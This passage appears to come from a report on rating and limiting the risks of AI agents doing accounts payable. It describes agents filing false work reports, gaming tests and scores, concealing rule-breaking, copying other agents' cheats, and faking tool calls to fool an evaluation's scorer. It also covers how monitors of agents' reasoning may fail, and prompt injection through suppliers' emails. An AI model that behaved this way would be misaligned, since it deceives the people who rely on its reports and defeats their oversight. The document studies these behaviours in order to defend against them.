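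Some tasks do need both outsiders' text and the power to act. An agent can't answer a supplier without reading the supplier's email and looking at the ledger. But software can restrict the agent to that supplier's records and let it reply only to the address on file. A successful attack might then produce a misleading reply, but it couldn't send one supplier's prices to another. This restriction would be somewhat inconvenient for the company, since the agent could no longer answer a question that involved two suppliers.

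Handling complaints is harder, because the agent has to read a customer's story and decide whether to give money back. A form can't replace the story, so the company has to limit how much the agent can refund. It might set limits of $50 per customer and $500 a day, and have a clerk decide any refund that would exceed either one. An attacker who succeeded on every attempt would still get no more than $500 a day.

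## Rating deception, where seeing no failures proves little

An agent can deceive a company without an outsider's help. The likelihood of deception is hard to rate because the ratings come from counting failures, and a deceptive agent hides its failures from the people counting them. If reviewers find no cases in a trial, the agent may be honest, or they may have missed the deception.

### Three kinds of deception

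An accounts-payable agent could falsely report completed work, such as by telling a clerk that it compared every invoice with its delivery record when it opened only half of them. It could also game a test or score. If the company judges the agent by how many invoices match their orders, the agent might copy the order's total into the invoice field so that the two always agree. It might also conceal something in pursuit of another goal. For example, an agent told to pay suppliers on time might bypass an approval limit and hide this so that nobody stops it.

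False reports, gamed scores and concealment need separate rows because different evidence exposes them. A false report contradicts the records of the work, and a gamed score drops when someone applies a check the agent hasn't seen. An agent that is concealing something may alter the records themselves.

False reports are the best measured of the three. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents did. Thirty-seven percent of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 13 percent contained three or more. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69 percent overstated the agent's success. One agent passed 225 tests but sent the finished code to the wrong place, then reported "Done". The sessions came from programmers who agreed to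 publish their logs, so the rate may differ in other work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, in which 12 models were asked to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code or a software team's list of planned work. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 percent of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55 percent of all runs ended in a misleading report. The prompts did not encourage lying, and the files were short enough for every model to read. But the tasks were deliberately demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

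The false claims also hid worse work. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file.

Neither study assessed intent, so both counts may include honest mistakes. Intent has little effect on severity, since a false report misleads the clerk who relies on it whether or not it was deliberate. But intent can greatly affect detection, because an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to evade the company's checks.

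The rate of gaming depends heavily on the set-up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In a later experiment, a single sentence led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. It told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. An agent that admits to such a shortcut has broken a rule but hasn't deceived anyone, so the worksheet should distinguish rule-breaking from deception.

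Nobody has a comparable rate for concealment in ordinary work. According to Smyth and colleagues, studies of concealment typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, so the results partly reflect the scenario. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests, found that covert action depends on both the model and how easy the environment makes it.

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity evaluation. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. This is one of the few counts from a real incident, and it is a minimum because a good forgery would leave no clear evidence.

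### What a clean audit leaves open

The number of cases a team sees depends on how many there are and how good the team is at finding them:

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection

Developers' complaints probably reveal only a minority of coding agents' false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 programming sessions and relied on developers' objections to identify problems. Yang and colleagues drew 1,221 examples of inaccurate reporting from that study. Even if every example came from a different session, they would cover only about 6 percent of sessions. By checking reports, Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and developers may ignore small errors.

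Suppose a company audits 1,000 of its agent's tasks and finds no deception. By the rule of three, the rate of deception that its audits would catch could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. Dividing that by the share of cases the audits catch gives a ceiling for the true rate. The table shows the results for a company with 2,000 tasks a month. The last column assumes that the company applies the same check to every task, early enough to prevent harm.

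| Share of cases audits catch | Highest plausible true rate | O | Cases a month, at most | Escapes a month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33% | 5–6 | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5–6 | 12 | 6 |
| 10% | 3% | 7–8 | 60 | 54 |
| 1% | 30% | 9–10 | 600 | 594 |

The same clean audit is consistent with less than one escape a month or with nearly 600, so a team can't rate likelihood and detection separately. Suppose one person enters a low O because nobody has seen the failure, and another enters a high D because it would be hard to see. The high D weakens the case for the low O, since the harder a failure is to see, the less reason the team has to think it's rare. The team should estimate detection first and use that estimate to work out the likelihood.

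A team can plant known cases to measure how well its controls detect false reports, just as it can for ordinary errors, by collecting real false reports and mixing them with accurate ones. This method works poorly for concealment, because the team can only plant examples that somebody has already caught. Those are likely to be the clumsier ones, so the test will make the controls look better than they are.

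Another method is to run two different checks on the same tasks. Suppose a clerk redoes 500 tasks and finds 20 false reports, while a program that reads the logs finds 24, including 16 of the clerk's. The program caught 80 percent of the clerk's cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, there were about 30 in total, two more than the 28 the checks found between them. This assumes the program is no more likely to miss a case the clerk missed than one the clerk found. If both miss the same well-hidden cases, the estimate will be too low. If neither check finds anything, this method can't produce an estimate.

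Even a perfect audit of a trial may not show how an agent behaves in real work, because the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Smyth and colleagues point out that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the rates in their study are minimums. A company can reduce this problem by auditing a random sample of real work and giving the agent no sign of which tasks are in the sample.

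### A guess that decides the priority

The car industry's action priority table makes the difficulty worse. For a failure with severity and detection ratings of 10, the priority is low if the likelihood rating is 1 and high if it is 2.

No realistic amount of testing could settle which number is right. On the scale suggested earlier for agents, ratings of 1 and 2 both mean fewer than one failure in 10,000 tasks. If audits caught every case, the team would need about 30,000 tasks with no failures found to support either rating. If audits caught 10 percent of cases, it would need 300,000. If they caught 1 percent, it would need 3 million, which would take 125 years at 2,000 tasks a month.

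A likelihood of 1 is meant for impossible failures. An agent that can write a report can write a false one, so a careful team would never enter a 1 for deception. Every deception row with severity and detection ratings of 10 would then have a high priority. That is safer than a low priority, but it would not distinguish an agent that lies once in a million tasks from one that lies every day.

### Is deception hard to detect by definition?

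Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply FMEA to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The entry is one of several short illustrations in a table of risk-analysis methods:

| Column | Entry, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Component | The system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback |
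| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but above zero |
| Detection | Extremely low, because deception is by definition not obvious |

"Extremely low" refers to the chance of detection, which corresponds to a D of 9 or 10. That may well be the right rating for some systems, but the reason given for it is wrong, because a detection rating describes how well a particular control finds a particular failure. A forged invoice isn't obvious either, yet a clerk can expose it by phoning the supplier. If the definition of deception fixed the rating, no control could improve it, and a team would have no reason to add one.

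The entry also combines detecting the model's hidden disposition with detecting the harmful action. The disposition may be very hard to find by watching a model that behaves well whenever its inputs look like a test. But a company that cannot tell whether its agent has secret goals may still be able to block a payment to an unapproved account.

Current evidence doesn't support a rating of "extremely low" for every kind of concealment. Rein (2026) writes in the METR article *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This sample is somewhat biased, because an incident that left no evidence wouldn't have been recorded.

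The occurrence rating has a weaker basis than the detection rating. If the chance of detection is extremely low, the absence of known cases is almost no evidence that the failure is rare. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the "extreme criticality score" justifies more investment in measuring and reducing the risk. More measurement is sensible, but the score wouldn't be extreme on the usual scales. Ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection give a risk priority number of 200 out of 1,000, just above the 192 for an agent that leaves the payment date out of a reply to a supplier. The possible harm and how little anyone knows about its likelihood are better reasons to investigate deceptive alignment than the score.

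Many developers try to detect concealment by having one model read another's written reasoning, but ratings based on that method may soon be out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told about the monitoring. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded from imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. *SchemeArena* also includes covert actions with no sign of a plan in the written reasoning, so this kind of monitoring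 cannot catch everything.

### When cheating spreads

Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents have done. In most of Vaid's 17 experiments, agents could open a shared record of code that their teammates had submitted, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

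The 7 percent rate for agents working alone and the 94 percent rate would both get a likelihood rating of 9 or 10 on the scale for agents, so the worksheet should show the measured rates. It should also record in the operating envelope whether agents can see each other's work, because a trial of one agent is weak evidence of how a team with a shared record will behave.

Cheats spread even after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced cheating only from 96 to 68 percent. One likely reason is that other agents can learn a method that passes the faulty test even from rejected code. A control can therefore deserve a good detection rating for the first cheat even if later cheats become more likely.

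The effect could continue after the original task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only empty records. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference.

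Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the networks' second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In a set of teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

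Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers usually planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the 94 percent figure is not a forecast for accounts payable. But if several agents share a log of accepted invoice matches, the team should add a row for agents copying one another's shortcuts and test the agents together.

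### Checking the work instead of the report

A good reply to much of this pessimism is that a company can often check the facts without working out what the agent intended, because a false report usually concerns something that either happened or didn't.

Yang and colleagues tested this by giving a model, GPT-6 Astra, each report and the records of the work, and having it check every claim against the records, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. If the company acts on the alarms in time, these catch rates would justify detection ratings of 4 or 5 for the careful check and 6 or 7 for the simple request, all well below 10.

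Accounts payable has plenty of records to check against, though each leaves something open.

| Agent's report | Where to check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid 214 invoices" | Bank's list of payments | Whether the company owed the money |
| "I rang the supplier" | Telephone company's call log | What the supplier said |
| "I compared every invoice with its delivery record" | Log of which records the agent opened | Whether the agent read and compared them |
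| "I based the estimate on past invoices" | Log of invoices opened, and the calculation | Whether the estimate is reasonable |

Opening a file is weak evidence of reading it. In the file-review tests, Smyth and colleagues found that 18 percent of the agents that opened every file read less than half of the lines. For important tasks, a clerk should redo a random sample of the comparisons.

The records also have to be outside the agent's control. A log the agent can edit, or a summary it writes of its own actions, is only another report from the agent. For example, the bank's own list of payments is better evidence than a payment log on a computer where the agent can change files. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record them as carefully as other security systems.

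Companies can make reports easier to check by asking for specific evidence. Instead of "All new accounts verified", an agent could write, "Compared 12 new accounts with the suppliers' letters; telephoned nine suppliers; three calls still to make." A clerk can check each part and see what remains to be done. Yang and colleagues warn against scoring agents only on the absence of false claims, because that would favour reports that leave things out. For example, an agent could avoid making a false claim about the telephone calls by not mentioning them.

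It also makes sense to check reports routinely, because in accounts payable the money may be gone before anyone becomes suspicious. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took a median of three more messages from the user.

### Filling in the row

A team could set the detection rating at 10 for all deception. This is simple, and it is cautious if the team also never enters a likelihood of 1. But a fixed 10 doesn't reflect the evidence that direct checks catch most false reports, and the rating wouldn't improve if the company added such checks. The team would also still have to guess the likelihood.

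A minimum likelihood rating of 2 would rule out the most dangerous guess, which is 1. That is enough to stop the action priority table from giving a low priority to a catastrophic deception with a detection rating of 10. A team that can measure how often its audits catch deception should set the minimum higher, based on the upper limit on the true rate of deception. For example, if 1,000 audits found nothing and each had a 10 percent chance of catching a case, the likelihood rating shouldn't be below 7. If the team has no idea what its audits would catch, any minimum it chooses is arbitrary and makes the rating no better informed.

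A range shows the uncertainty and can still support a decision. Suppose each undetected false report costs $50, and delegation saves $12,000 a month. After 1,000 clean audits, the highest plausible loss is about $33 a month if the checks catch 90 percent of false reports, $2,700 if they catch 10 percent and $29,700 if they catch 1 percent. This loss would exceed the savings only if the checks caught less than about 2.4 percent. The team therefore only needs good evidence that the detection rate is above that level, which planting a few dozen false reports would probably provide.

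The range is much less helpful for a catastrophic failure. If each escape cost $900,000, the highest plausible loss would be $600,000 a month even if checks caught 90 percent of cases. No practical number of audits would lower that figure to an acceptable level.

For failures like that, the team can leave likelihood and detection blank and limit the agent's permissions as it would for prompt injection, assuming that the agent will misuse its access and lie about it. The company then loses some of the benefit of delegation, possibly to prevent something that would never have happened. Blank ratings are also easy to overlook, so the team should write "not rated" in the row and list the permissions that the agent must not have.

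The best choice depends on the kind of deception. For false reports, a range based on measured detection is usually practical. For gaming, the team can also use a range, but only if the agent can't see or change the checks used to measure it. Numbers are least trustworthy for concealment, because the agent may be working to make them look good, so it's better to limit the agent's permissions.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent all harm from deception, because sometimes the company acts on the agent's report. An agent that estimates unbilled costs could mislead managers even without access to a bank account. The company can have a person make a separate estimate before seeing the agent's and investigate any large difference. If nobody has time for that, it is safer to leave the estimate to a person.

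## Choosing a delegation level: a worked example

Suppose a manager proposes that the agent take over accounts payable, with a clerk auditing a sample of its work. The company can decide separately for each task. On the figures below, it should let the agent match invoices as proposed, involve a person more closely in three other tasks, and leave one task to a person. Every rate, price, time and rating in the example is illustrative.

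### Five levels

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | Nothing | The whole task |
| Drafting | Prepares the work but has no permission to act | Corrects the draft, then acts |
| Approval | Acts, but only after software has received a person's approval | Approves or rejects each action |
| Sampled audit | Acts without waiting | Checks a sample of the work |
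| Acting alone | Acts without waiting | Steps in only if someone reports a problem |

Automatic checks can run at any of these levels. A person sees all the work at both the drafting and approval levels, but only the person can act at the drafting level. A drafting agent can't send an email even if someone hijacks it. An agent at the approval level can send one if the software fails or the person approves the email without reading it.

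Published scales divide the range of delegation differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver sees only risky or failed steps, so that level falls between approval and sampled audit in the table. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a top level for agents that can pass authority to other agents. A company using this report's five levels can treat that ability as one more permission to grant or withhold.

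### A procedure in three steps

1. Exclude any level at which a severe, irreversible failure has no independent control.
2. If outsiders can write what the agent reads, or nobody can check its account of its work, remove permissions until the company could tolerate the worst the agent could do.
3. Among the remaining levels, choose the one with the lowest total of labour, review and expected loss. "Person only" is one of the candidates.

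A control is independent if it acts before the harm occurs, the agent can't change it, and it relies on evidence the agent didn't write. A program that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts qualifies if a clerk records the confirmations. A manager's review of the agent's summary doesn't qualify, and neither does a check by a second copy of the same model. "Severe" could mean a severity rating of 7 or more, or any loss the company couldn't afford.

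Removing a permission can make a failure less severe, so after removing one, the team should recheck which delegation levels the first step excludes. The team considers costs last because calculating expected loss requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for attacks or well-hidden deception.

Several parts of the procedure come from published work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and giving agents only the access they need. The procedure's first step is stricter because it includes checking whether the approver has independent evidence. The concern about work that nobody can check comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who say such tasks need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

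Expected loss comes from the cost-based versions of FMEA. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a similar formula for agents, which adds the cost of automated steps, the extra cost of steps that go to a person, and a penalty for each mistake the agent makes on its own. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, also look for the cheapest form of oversight, but only among those that meet a reliability target.

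Four parts of this procedure are new: the order of the steps, the test for independence, the return to the first step, and the exact boundaries between the five levels. Nobody has tested the whole procedure in a company.

### The proposal, task by task

The table rates one important task from each of the five parts of accounts payable at the delegation level the manager proposes, in which the agent acts and a clerk audits a sample. Each column covers one accidental failure. The last row gives the level the procedure selects. All figures are illustrative.

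| | Match invoices | Answer suppliers | Enter bank details | Release payment run | Estimate unbilled costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Accepts a wrong amount | Misleads a supplier | Enters a wrong digit | Pays the same list twice | Estimate is far too low |
| Tasks a month | 2,000 | 400 | 12 | 4 | 50 |
| Failures in trial | 40 in 2,000 | 4 in 100 | 0 in 300 | 0 in 60 | 2 in 100 |
| Severity (S) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
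| Likelihood (O) | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Detection (D) | 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| RPN | 175 | 216 | 72 | 720 | 630 |
| Action priority | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Failure rate used | 2% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Stopped in time | 85% | 25% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape rate | 0.3% | 3% | 0.02% | 5% | 2% |
| Loss per escape | $200 | $30 | $7,000 | $45,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,200 | $360 | $17 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
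| Level chosen | Sampled audit | Approval | Drafting | Drafting | Person only |

The likelihood ratings use the highest plausible failure rate given each trial's results. The expected losses use the observed failure rate, or the highest plausible rate if the trial found no failures. The $45,000 figure assumes that the agent pays a $900,000 run twice and that suppliers never return 5 percent of the duplicate payment.

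The failure rates should come from the company's own trials, since published tests of similar work are only a rough guide. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded on every invoice reconciliation they attempted, but real invoices may be messier. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a harder exercise, in which an agent must ask questions to learn a company's rules and then flag faulty invoices. It calls a missed fault the costly error, but gives the share of faults caught a weight of only 30 percent in the score. If a third of the invoices were faulty, an agent that missed one fault in ten and did everything else perfectly would lose only about four points out of 100. The exercise also has only 60 scored invoices, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a 5 percent failure rate.

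### Where an RPN threshold goes wrong

A company that delegated every task with a risk priority number below 100 would accept the proposal for only one of the five tasks, entering bank details, which is one of the worst to hand over.

The RPN of 72 is for a typing error, which the hourly comparison program and the 24-hour block on new accounts would almost always catch. The expected loss also looks low, at $17 a month. But under the proposal, the agent also reads the supplier's letter and records that someone has confirmed the change. A fraudster who hijacked the agent could make it enter a new account and write a false confirmation, and the program would find that the two matched. The worst result is a misdirected payment run of $900,000. The attack has no likelihood rating, so its RPN can't be calculated and compared with the threshold.

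Spinellis (2026) describes a human case of the same weakness in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. At Barings Bank, Nick Leeson effectively controlled both trading and the back office that should have checked it, so he was able to hide losses until the bank collapsed in 1995. The official inquiry criticised the bank's managers for, among other failures, not separating these duties.

The first step therefore rules out sampled audit and acting alone for bank details. Approval would still be allowed if a clerk phoned the supplier before approving. But outsiders write the letters the agent reads, so the second step removes the agent's permission to edit the supplier file. That leaves drafting. The agent fills in a form and looks up the phone number already on file, then a clerk calls the supplier and enters the account.

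This caution costs very little. A clerk paid $30 an hour spends 30 minutes on each change, or $180 a month for all 12. Drafting reduces that to $120. Even if the agent did everything for free, the company would save only $2,160 a year, and one successful $900,000 attack about every 400 years would cancel out those savings.

### Releasing the payment run

The payment run contains no text from outsiders, but it also fails the first step, because the clerk checks the bank statement only after the money has gone. This rules out sampled audit and acting alone.

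The remaining options are approval and drafting. With approval, the agent would have access to the bank, and software would hold the payment until a manager agreed. With drafting, the agent would prepare the list and the manager would release it on the bank's website. Approval takes the manager about 25 minutes per run and drafting about 30, so drafting costs $10 a month more. The company can't use expected loss to choose between them, because 60 clean trials leave any failure rate up to 5 percent plausible, and at four runs a month it would take years to learn much more. But the extra cost of drafting is small, and it keeps the agent out of the bank altogether.

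The manager could also pay a list twice, so a program that blocks a second payment of any list is worth having whether the manager or an agent releases the run.

A company with stronger controls might reasonably choose a higher level. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them. Terminal 3 says the agent never sees salaries or bank details. Such a limit is an independent control, although the agent could still make mistakes within it.

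### Comparing the costs that remain

For the other three tasks, the choice of level depends on cost. The table gives the monthly total of labour, review and expected loss at each level, again with illustrative figures. It leaves out the agent's fee, which at 20 cents a task would not change any of the choices.

| Task | Person only | Drafting | Approval | Sampled audit | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
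| Match invoices | $6,600 | $4,400 | $3,600 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Answer suppliers | $1,470 | $696 | $520 | $410 | $360 |
| Estimate unbilled costs | $1,750 | $2,225 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The first column is the human baseline. A clerk takes six minutes to match an invoice and gets 1 percent of them wrong. The clerk's matching costs $6,000 a month. The automatic checks catch 85 percent of the clerk's errors, as they do the agent's, leaving three clerk errors a month at $200 each.

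The agent makes twice as many mistakes as the clerk both in matching invoices and in estimating unbilled costs. Delegating the matching still saves money, because it reduces labour costs by $5,700 a month after audit costs and adds $600 in mistakes. Delegating the estimates would lose money, because they take a clerk only about eight hours a month, worth $250, and the agent's extra mistakes would cost $1,500.

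Checking the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can give a plausible reason for a wrong figure and nobody can be sure of the right one until the invoice arrives. The second step therefore rules out letting the agent enter estimates in the accounts, and the remaining levels are "drafting" and "person only". With drafting, the clerk spends half as long on each estimate but catches only 30 percent of the agent's serious errors, so the total is higher than if the clerk worked alone.

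The agent could still help check the clerk's estimates. Suppose the clerk makes each estimate first, then compares it with the agent's and investigates large differences. If this takes an extra hour a month and catches half of the clerk's serious errors, the total falls from $1,750 to $1,030.

For matching, acting alone appears to be $300 a month cheaper than sampled audit, because the audits catch too few errors to pay for themselves directly. But that assumes the failure rate stays at 2 percent, and the company would need the audits to detect a change. Suppose a new model introduces an error that affects 4 percent of invoices and passes the automatic checks. That error would cost $16,000 a month, about 53 times the monthly saving from skipping audits. A monthly sample of 100 invoices would contain about four such errors.

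### A control that changes the level

Sampled audit is the right choice for matching only because automatic checks compare each invoice's prices, quantities and total with the order and the delivery record. Without these checks, all 40 of the agent's monthly errors would reach the next stage.

| Match invoices | Person only | Drafting | Approval | Sampled audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without automatic checks | $10,000 | $4,800 | $4,600 | $8,300 |
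| With automatic checks | $6,600 | $4,400 | $3,600 | $1,500 |

Adding the checks changes the cheapest level from approval, with a clerk opening the documents for every invoice, to sampled audit. The lowest total cost falls by $3,100 a month, so the savings would probably soon cover the cost of the checks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for cases where errors don't spread from one action to the next. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, the rule is to review every action, and otherwise to review none. A review here takes three minutes and costs $1.50. The expected harm per invoice is $4 without the automatic checks and $0.60 with them, so the rule agrees with the table that people should review every invoice without the checks and none with them.

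The rule overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. With the automatic checks in place, a clerk might catch half of the remaining errors, so reviewing an invoice would prevent only 30 cents of harm. It is better to compare the cost of a review with the harm it would prevent.

If errors do spread, reviewing part of the work can be cheapest. In one example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and nearly all of them when the harm reaches 80 percent of that cost. The agent should not use its own past matches as examples, because errors in matching could then spread.

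### A doubled input that reverses the choice

The agent needs tighter permissions for replying to suppliers before the company compares costs. If the agent can read the whole ledger and email any address, a hijacker could use it to cause a severe, irreversible leak, which rules out sampled audit and letting the agent act alone. Restricting the agent to one supplier's records and the address on file lowers the worst severity from 8 to 4 and makes both levels available again.

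On the figures in the table, sampled audit costs $110 a month less than approval. But the 4 percent failure rate comes from only 100 trial replies, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent. The next table shows what happens if it is 8 percent.

| Answer suppliers | 4% of replies wrong | 8% of replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | $520 | $640 |
| Sampled audit | $410 | $770 |

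If the failure rate doubles, approval costs $130 a month less than the other level. The two levels cost the same at a failure rate of about 5.8 percent, which is well within the range consistent with the trial results.

The company should begin with approval, mainly to get a better estimate of the failure rate. After three months, a clerk will have read 1,200 replies, enough to tell a 4 percent failure rate from an 8 percent one. If the rate turns out to be 4 percent, waiting will have cost $330.

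This works only if the clerk really reads the replies. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's work, because a low rate can indicate rubber-stamping. In this example, the agent gets 16 of 400 replies wrong, automatic checks stop four, and the clerk should reject or change eight of the other 12, or about 2 percent of all replies. A month with no corrections would therefore be more worrying than one with ten.

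The company could also divide the replies by type. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, discusses a similar agent that answers customers' billing questions. The agent may send a standard answer about an invoice's status if the records agree, but it must escalate anything involving hardship, fraud or a repeated complaint, and it can't waive a fee. Holmström recommends writing these limits into an internal "delegation contract" that also states what evidence the agent needs before acting and who is accountable. The accounts-payable team could use sampled audit for status questions and keep approval for disputes.

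### Whether the reviewer and the savings are real

Review can lower accuracy if the reviewer isn't good enough. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated an environmental AI system that was right 92.7 percent of the time by itself. When the system passed selected cases to a reviewer who was right 95 percent of the time, overall accuracy rose to 93.6 percent. With a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time, it fell to 91.3 percent. A company should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers introduce, as well as how many they catch.

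A company can also get more from its reviewers by sending them the cases the agent most likely got wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. But to bring overall accuracy to 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. A small difference in accuracy between two agents can therefore matter less than how easily people can tell which answers are wrong.

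Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose the form of oversight and another to test it. An accounts-payable team should do the same, because the level that turns out cheapest of five in a single trial may do so partly by chance.

Labour savings are also easy to overestimate. Pal and Bhattacharya analysed a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. They counted a step as suitable for automation if the records held enough similar cases, the next step was fairly predictable, and the value wasn't too high. Under one set of limits, 72.2 percent of steps qualified, but only 49.6 percent of purchases consisted entirely of such steps. Requiring the next step to be more predictable reduced these figures to 53.3 and 7.1 percent.

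They also simulated a simple agent that always chose the most common next step. Without human help, it made all the same choices as the staff in 16.1 percent of later purchases. A modern language model would probably do better, and a choice that differs from the staff's isn't always wrong. But the difference between steps and whole purchases matters for any agent. If only half of the 2,000 invoices stayed within the agent's operating envelope, the saving from delegating the matching would drop from $5,100 a month to about $2,550.

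### How other frameworks would decide

The closest published relative of the cost comparison is Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator*, an online tool that multiplies each failure's probability by its damage, adds the results and compares the total with a budget. Its example is a customer support bot:

| Failure | Probability | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | $500 | $25 |
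| Leaked customer data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Harmful content | 0.01 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Crash or endless loop | 0.02 | $1,000 | $20 |

The total is $195 a month, well below the example's budget of $500. But the calculation leaves out the number of tasks, so the total is correct only if each probability covers a whole month. If 5 percent is instead the chance that any one answer is wrong, a bot that gives 400 answers a month would produce 20 wrong ones, costing $10,000. The calculator also has no separate entries for detection, labour or the errors of the people who do the job now. Its suggestions for a system over budget are sensible, though: making failures less likely, limiting permissions, splitting the system into smaller parts, or requiring approval for risky actions.

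A companion page, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, separates accidents from "defection", where a system pursues something other than its owner's interests. In its example, an agent that coordinates others has a total risk of $520, including $400 from a 0.4 percent chance that it deliberately grants excessive permissions. The page gives no evidence for the 0.4 percent, and it warns that its general estimates of how much risk comes from defection are highly uncertain. Limiting the agent's permissions avoids the need to estimate that chance.

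Singapore's guidance uses fewer numbers. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The guidance treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each, such as the agent's autonomy, its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. The organisation has to judge for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

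IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that could require approval include making payments and sending communications. A company that followed this closely would keep requiring approval for every reply to a supplier, even if three months of data supported switching to sampled audit. That seems too cautious for a message about when an invoice will be paid, but reasonable for one that admits liability.

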